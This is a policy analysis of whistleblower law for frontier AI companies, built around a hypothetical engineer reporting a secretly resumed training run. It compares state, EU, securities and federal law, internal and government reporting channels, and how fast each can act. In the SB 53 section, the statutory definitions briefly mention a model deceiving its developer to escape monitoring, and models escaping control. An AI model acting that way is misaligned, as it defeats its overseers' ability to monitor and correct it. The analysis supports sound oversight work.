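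The engineer's company has therefore broken the law if its framework included the pause, but SB 53 did not require the framework to include one. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Decisions to start or stop training are not on the list. A promise in an essay, or in an agreement like the White House Accord, is not part of the framework unless the company adds it.

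SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The spokesman's assurance to reporters may break this rule even if the framework never mentioned a pause. The company could reply that the pause had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or that the spokesman spoke reasonably and in good faith, which the statute accepts as a defense. If the company has said nothing since the essay, the ban is unlikely to help, because the chief executive may have made the promise sincerely.

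A company could also try to avoid a violation by changing its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It might delete the pause on the day it restarts the run, publish the deletion a month later and argue that it never broke the version in force. A court might well reject this argument, since the public would have been reading the old version all month. But the company could get far into the run before publishing the change, since a month is about half the time DeepSeek said it needed to pre-train its V3 model.

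The $1 million penalty is too small to deter a large developer. It is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a rival that kept its own promise can't. The duty to follow the framework probably matters more for its effect on witnesses. It makes a broken promise a violation of law, and most whistleblower statutes protect only people who report violations.

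Making frameworks binding gives companies a reason to keep definite promises out of them. A lawyer may let the chief executive announce a pause in an essay but strike the same sentence from the framework. Developers that want a shared commitment to bind them could each add identical wording to their frameworks, without a contract between competitors.

A promise made only in an essay might still be enforceable under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and it could argue the same about a broken safety promise. It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. That seems harder to show for a promise to pause a training run than for a promise about handling customers' data.

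### The employees SB 53 covers

SB 53's own whistleblower rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities qualifies, but a cluster engineer probably does not. Of the twenty witnesses in the earlier example of a secret training run, the safety specialist clearly qualifies and the two managers might.

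A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in the value of shares

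The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Suppose the safety specialist reports the run instead of the engineer, and the company made its promise only in an essay. The specialist can show that the company broke its promise, but a broken promise is not evidence that 50 people might die. The best evidence of that danger may be the company's own reason for pausing. If the chief executive wrote that the model might escape control, the specialist can argue that resuming the run without a fix brings the danger back. An essay that said only that society needed time to adapt would not help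 much.

Some serious dangers fall outside the definition. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, gives the hypothetical example of tests showing that a model provides extremely effective guidance on attacks with conventional explosives. LawAI was criticizing an early draft of SB 53, but the final version doesn't list conventional explosives either.

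Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, rival developers or external evaluators. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The attorney general may pass them to other parts of government, but companies that relied on the commitment might learn it was broken only if the state sued.

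SB 53 forbids developers from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. A contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully keep an evaluator from contacting the attorney general. But the ban doesn't stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who goes to the press.

If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the burden of proof favors the employee. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose the company says that the employee mishandled confidential files, and the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed them for that alone. The company would win under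 the ordinary civil standard but should lose under SB 53, because 60% is not clear and convincing.

The court can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, which matters because AI developers are well-funded opponents.

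Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes this requirement despite her criticism of the law. Telling employees their rights could help with the confusion about reporting that AIWI found in its interviews, but only among the minority of staff the law covers.

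### California's older whistleblower law

The engineer's best protection is an older, more general statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects all employees in the state who report to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of law. The engineer would still be protected if the job turned out to be permitted work on an old model, as long as her mistake was reasonable.

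SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees its own rules don't cover. SB 53 makes it illegal to break a framework, and the older law lets any California employee report the violation. The engineer has a strong claim if the framework included the pause and a fairly good one if the spokesman lied about it. If the promise appeared only in an essay, she probably has no claim, because there is no violation to report. LawAI considers this the most important gap in the statute.

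The statute applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it protects evaluators, who routinely raise safety concerns. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, warn that in some states an employer could argue that such people were only doing their jobs, not whistleblowing. The guide also recommends copying a rule from another California law, SB 497, which presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Most of the retaliation in ECI's surveys began within three weeks, so this presumption would often apply.

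### New York and Illinois

If the engineer worked in New York, she might be protected without having to report a violation. Ganz and Koch recommend New York's general whistleblower law as a model because it also protects reports of dangers to public health and safety. The Illinois statute, as LawAI quotes it, covers anyone with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Neither standard requires a minimum number of deaths. She would still have to explain why the run was dangerous, which a cluster engineer may not be able to do.

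New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A similar Illinois bill, SB 315, was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. Laws like these let more employees outside California report a broken framework as a violation of their own state's law.

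### The European Union

The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. Kodama and Chen expected this protection to become enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which would include a colleague in Paris but not the engineer in San Francisco. The directive protects reports made inside the company or to an authority. It also protects public disclosures in some circumstances, such as when the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. None of the American laws above clearly protects someone who goes to the press.

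Breaking a promise to pause does not in itself breach the AI Act, so the colleague would have to connect the secret run to a duty under the act, such as assessing a model's systemic risks. The response could also come late, because the directive gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report but three months to provide substantive feedback. A fast developer could finish pre-training in less time.

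OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe. On its face, this would protect the San Francisco engineer even if nobody had broken a law. But the promise comes from the company, and it is unclear how she could enforce it in an American court. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the act.

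### What changes when a developer lists its shares

US securities law protects people who report that a company has deceived investors about something important enough to affect their decisions. A false claim in a share prospectus that the company had paused its most dangerous training run could qualify.

A private developer can also commit securities fraud when it sells shares. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation to the SEC, and whistleblowers cited it in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who have reported to the SEC and allows them double back pay, but it does not protect an employee who has told only her manager.

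An employee who reports shareholder fraud internally can be unprotected until the company lists on a stock market. After the listing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report such fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. A listed company also has to publish regular reports, so it makes many more statements that an employee could recognize as false. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were already listed when they took part in the AI commitments, and Anthropic was preparing to list in the autumn of 2026.

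The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows how much the definition of a covered worker can matter. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI of the federal bill of that name, cites two senators who objected that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many of these whistleblowers worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. That ruling might protect some external evaluators who report a fraud on investors.

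### Federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Its definition of an employer covers nearly any business that pays someone for work, with no threshold for computing power (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The bill would protect employees who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone in the company with authority to address the problem.

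Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, if the company retaliated, the engineer would first complain to the Labor Department. She could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest and compensation for legal costs. The U.S. House of Representatives has a matching bill, under which no contract could waive these rights.

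The Senate bill would help the engineer less than its reputation suggests. SB 53 is a California law, so breaking a framework it requires would not count as a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues call this result perverse and propose extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The engineer could instead claim that the run was dangerous, but the company might answer that it had added new monitoring before resuming. In a compartmentalized company, she could not tell whether it had, or whether the monitoring was adequate.

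The remedies also fit AI engineers' pay imperfectly. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in shares. If double back pay counted only cash, a dismissed engineer would recover roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work. That is close to her normal pay, but it would not cover any rise in the value of shares she lost just before a listing. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may also have to leave the country before a court hears her case.

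In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Neither the amendment nor the original bill seems to have become law.

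In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A developer that broke its plan would then violate federal law. The draft would protect employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement or Congress. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* lists the draft's remedies, which are much like those in Grassley's bill and include double back pay.

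On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced part of this draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes frameworks, audits and incident reports but doesn't mention whistleblowers. After the Hugging Face attack, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

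### Danger, trade secrets and contractors

The strongest reason to protect reports of danger, given in the right-to-warn letter, is that many AI risks are still legal. LawAI gives the example of a company releasing a model that its own tests show can help someone make a biological weapon. Sayidali and colleagues respond to worries about vagueness by noting that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger". Courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe.

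The phrase about a company's failure to respond is more troublesome. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove it. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any step it had taken. If the phrase is meant to give companies a fair chance to fix problems first, a deadline for responding could do that and would be much easier to apply.

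Even without that phrase, a danger standard does not suit broken commitments well. A pause may be valuable because every developer observes it, even though no single training run poses a specific danger. The engineer has good evidence that her company is cheating but little evidence of what the model could do. A law could instead protect anyone who gives a regulator evidence that a developer has materially broken a public safety promise. None of the federal bills seems to take this approach.

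Federal trade secret law exempts confidential reports only if they concern suspected violations of law. The engineer could give the attorney general job logs from the secret run if the framework had promised a pause, but sharing them could expose her to a lawsuit if the promise appeared only in an essay. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every disclosure that a whistleblower law protects.

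Companies have good reasons to oppose an unlimited exemption. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Limiting protection to confidential reports to government would largely solve both problems, but it would leave out the external evaluators that the 2026 commitments depend on.

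Specialists disagree about whether the law should protect public disclosure. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting it in American law because there is no precedent, although they acknowledge that international best practice protects it in grave cases. In an analysis from the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

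Contractors are easier to include, and Grassley's bill already covers those who work directly for a developer. It probably leaves out the staff of an evaluation organization that examines models through an unpaid partnership. If a staff member noticed the secret run, the developer could end the partnership or press the organization to dismiss that person. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, citing the existing protection for employees of federal contractors. This change would matter more as developers admit embedded evaluators.

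### Limits on state law

The Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of the federal approach want a single national standard for companies, and LawAI notes that employees outside California would also benefit from a national standard.

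Whistleblower groups had already opposed such a trade in a joint letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), in which they supported Grassley's bill but not in exchange for limits on state AI laws. They argued that employees would have little to report if the conduct that worried them was no longer illegal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but considers it harmful overall unless Congress changes its limits on state law.

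The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests that the whistleblower groups are partly right. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This provision has no end date. It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws such as SB 53.

If SB 53's framework duty no longer applied, the engineer could still rely on California's older whistleblower statute. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place general laws that don't target AI developers, and the older statute also protects reports of federal violations. Large developers would have a federal duty to comply with their frameworks, so she could report a broken pause commitment as a violation of that duty. The federal penalty would also be much larger, up to $1 million a day, so a two-month secret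 run could cost the developer about $60 million.

She could still lose protection in two situations. First, developers would have up to a year after the bill passed to publish a federal framework, but the limits on state law might apply immediately, so breaking a framework in the meantime might violate neither law. Second, the FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model. It would not cover the spokesman's false assurance to reporters, which SB 53 may forbid today.

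The table gives the engineer's likely position under each law. The New York and EU rows apply if she works there, and the Sarbanes-Oxley row applies if her employer's shares are publicly listed.

| Law | Pause in the framework | Pause only in an essay | Essay, then a false assurance | Main remedy or protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's own whistleblower rules | No, unless her job includes safety | No; safety staff must show catastrophic risk | No, unless her job includes safety | Court order, legal fees |
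| California's older statute | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Claim against her employer for retaliation |
| New York's general law | Probably | Only if she can show danger | Probably | Claim against her employer for retaliation |
| EU whistleblower directive | Only for a breach of the AI Act | Only for a breach of the AI Act | Only for a breach of the AI Act | Protection through national law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | If the assurance misled investors | Reinstatement, back pay |
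| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only for danger and a poor response | Only for danger and a poor response | Same, or if the assurance broke federal law | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, once the federal duty applies | Probably not | Unclear | Reinstatement, double back pay |

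## Reporting channels and what is known of their use

Even an employee protected by law needs to find someone who can act on the report in time. Suppose the cluster engineer in San Francisco reports the secretly resumed training run two weeks after it restarts, and the run takes two months. Whoever receives her report has about 46 days to stop the run before it finishes.

### Inside the company

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic risks and violations of the law. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

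The quarterly briefing can bring a report to the directors even if a manager would rather suppress it, but it may come late. If briefings are 91 days apart, there is only about a 50% chance that one falls within the engineer's 46 days. If the model's release is another seven months away, the directors should hear of the report well before then.

The engineer may not be able to use this process, because the company only has to offer it to covered employees, who work on safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the law would probably protect other staff who used it to report a violation, but a company might not give them access. Limiting access also makes anonymous reporters easier to identify. In the earlier example with twenty witnesses, at most three were covered employees, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out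 which of them wrote the report.

Beyond these requirements, companies design their own channels. Under OpenAI's policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), staff can report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the compliance team, which also runs an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized the earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

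If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the response would depend on how the company classified her report. OpenAI investigates "misconduct", which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally sends an update within 30 days. "AI safety concerns", which include noncompliance with its safety framework, receive a review that is "not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline. The reviewers can escalate a concern to the board's safety committee, or they can conclude that the matter was a business decision involving the appropriate people. Here, those people might be the executives who restarted the run.

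Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside service, according to AIWI. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which would help an engineer who saw a job in the queue and wasn't sure it was allowed. A separate internal policy covers violations of law and company rules. A promise that appears only in one of Amodei's essays might fall outside both policies.

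Google, Meta and xAI have not published full policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI explained that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees", which is a weak reason not to publish it. Meta is developing a protocol for AI risks under which every report would go to its Chief AI Officer and others. If that officer had approved the secret run, a report about it would go to one of the people it accused.

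The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, rates these policies on 29 items. The table gives some of its scores, out of 10, from the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgment within 7 days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
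| Feedback within 3 months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

A zero can simply mean that the institute found no information, so the scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Some of OpenAI's scores also look wrong. Its policy does provide for anonymous two-way contact, and the deadlines that earned it two perfect scores apply to misconduct but not to AI safety concerns.

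A company with a good policy can also have a bad record. Meta scored 10 for its list of the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

### Government offices

California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a developer has broken a law. The office's whistleblower hotline refers calls to whichever authority seems appropriate, so a report may go to another authority before anyone with technical knowledge reviews it. SB 53 also doesn't require the office to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

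The attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. One expert could probably tell whether the engineer's job logs were plausible. But the office would need the company's records, and perhaps a court order to get them, to establish that the run was the one the company had promised to pause.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every quarter, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the engineer reported a violation to this office, its staff could compare her account with what the company had told the state. But the office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two offices work together closely and that both gain access to specialists.

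The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in late November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can attach documents and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can ask developers for information and for access to evaluate their models. These powers make it better placed than the California offices to check a technical claim, although it is unclear how many specialists it can assign to one. The AI Office could act on the engineer's report only if the run breached the AI Act.

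US federal agencies are more limited as reporting channels. The SEC can investigate false statements to investors, but its expertise is in finance. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. Members of Congress can ask questions publicly, but they may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

### Lawyers, journalists and evaluators

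The engineer can safely tell a lawyer more than she can tell anyone else, because lawyers must keep their clients' secrets. Kodama and Chen recommend seeing one even before using an internal channel, and many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. A lawyer can't stop the run, but can tell her which recipient the law covers and what she may hand over.

Ganz and Koch describe Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a certain pattern of chip use suggests a new frontier model. The experts could help her interpret what she saw but could not confirm it, because she could not share the job logs. AIWI also refers insiders to lawyers and offers grants for their legal defense. After AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, an unnamed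 company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

American journalists may generally receive and publish documents that a source had no right to give them. The source takes most of the legal risk.

An external evaluator may receive only what its agreement with the developer allows. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from pre-release testing are confidential or need OpenAI's approval before publication. METR published after such a review and said that OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. SB 53 does not protect evaluators' staff who report what they find, although AIWI thinks they may be able to use Anthropic's internal channel.

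Companies differ on whether an employee may approach an evaluator without authorization. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and gave OpenAI and Meta none. OpenAI promises not to punish good-faith reports to government authorities but lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An OpenAI employee could therefore lawfully send a document to the attorney general and be dismissed for sending the same document to METR. The dismissals in October make this a practical concern, although the facts of those cases are disputed.

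### How often staff use these channels

No frontier developer seems to publish how many safety reports it receives, how many it investigates or what it does about them. All nine companies in the 2026 index scored zero for measuring how well their channels work. There also seem to be no published figures on reports about AI developers made to California's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services, or through the EU's reporting tool. The SEC publishes figures, but they cover tips about companies of every kind.

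Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold figures on whistleblowing cases, because a company can publish totals without identifying anyone. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Microsoft and Volkswagen also publish annual figures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The lack of data on internal channels matters most, because most whistleblowers probably start there. AIWI notes that three quarters of SEC award recipients in fiscal 2021 had first tried to resolve the problem inside their company. If the same is true at AI developers, the best evidence on how often staff see breaches is in the companies' own files.

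California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 also requires the state's attorney general to publish an anonymized annual report on disclosures from covered employees, starting the same year. Low totals would be hard to interpret unless the reports also showed how many employees had heard of each channel and how many of those who reported left their company within a year.

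### Time from report to action

The estimates below are rough guesses at how long after the engineer reports someone might order the company to stop or put it under strong pressure to do so. The estimate for the attorney general is based on the wait of at least half a year for an inspection of Theranos. The estimate for journalists allows up to four months, about the time between Frances Haugen's departure from Facebook and the first article based on her documents.

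| Channel | Deadline | Estimated time to action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Update within 30 days | 1–2 months |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | None | Unpredictable |
| SB 53 briefing to directors | Quarterly | 1–4 months |
| External evaluator already at work in the company | Depends on the agreement | About 1 month |
| Journalist | None | 2 weeks to 4 months |
| EU AI Office | 3 months, if it follows the EU's whistleblower directive | 3–9 months |
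| California's attorney general | None | 6 months or more |
| SEC | None | A year or more |

Only a company investigation, an evaluator, a journalist or a well-timed board meeting has a reasonable chance of stopping the run within 46 days. All four depend on luck or goodwill. The company must investigate its own leaders honestly, the evaluator must already be there and free to speak, and the journalist must find the engineer credible. Several of the slower channels could still prevent the finished model's release, but by then the company could have used it for months in its own research.

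Regulators could shorten these times by handling reports about ongoing training first. Within a few days, an official could ask the company whether the training run exists and order it to preserve the logs. If the company answered falsely, the state could pursue that as a second, simpler violation.

### Whether the other signatories find out

None of these channels seems to have a procedure for telling the other companies that made the commitment about a report. OpenAI shares reports internally only with people who need to know. The EU's tool is confidential. California's annual reports will be anonymized, so a rival could learn from them that someone had reported a violation, but not which company it concerned.

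Companies also make few promises to report on themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body when a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google said it aims to inform government authorities in some such cases, but did not mention informing other developers.

CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a channel through which companies that build on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office about that developer. A rival that is also a customer could use this channel to report a suspicion, but it would still need some way to learn what the AI Office found.

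In practice, the other signatories would learn of the breach if the attorney general sued, an evaluator published its findings or a newspaper ran the story. The newspaper would probably be the quickest, but American law gives the engineer the least protection for disclosures to the press.

The signatories could fix this by agreeing in advance that an evaluator or regulator may send all of them a short notice naming the company, the commitment and the date of the breach. The notice would contain no technical details, so it would reveal little that a competitor could exploit. To avoid false alarms, the evaluator or regulator should send it only after checking documents and hearing the company's reply. If that check were limited to two weeks, the other companies would hear of the engineer's run about a month before it finished.
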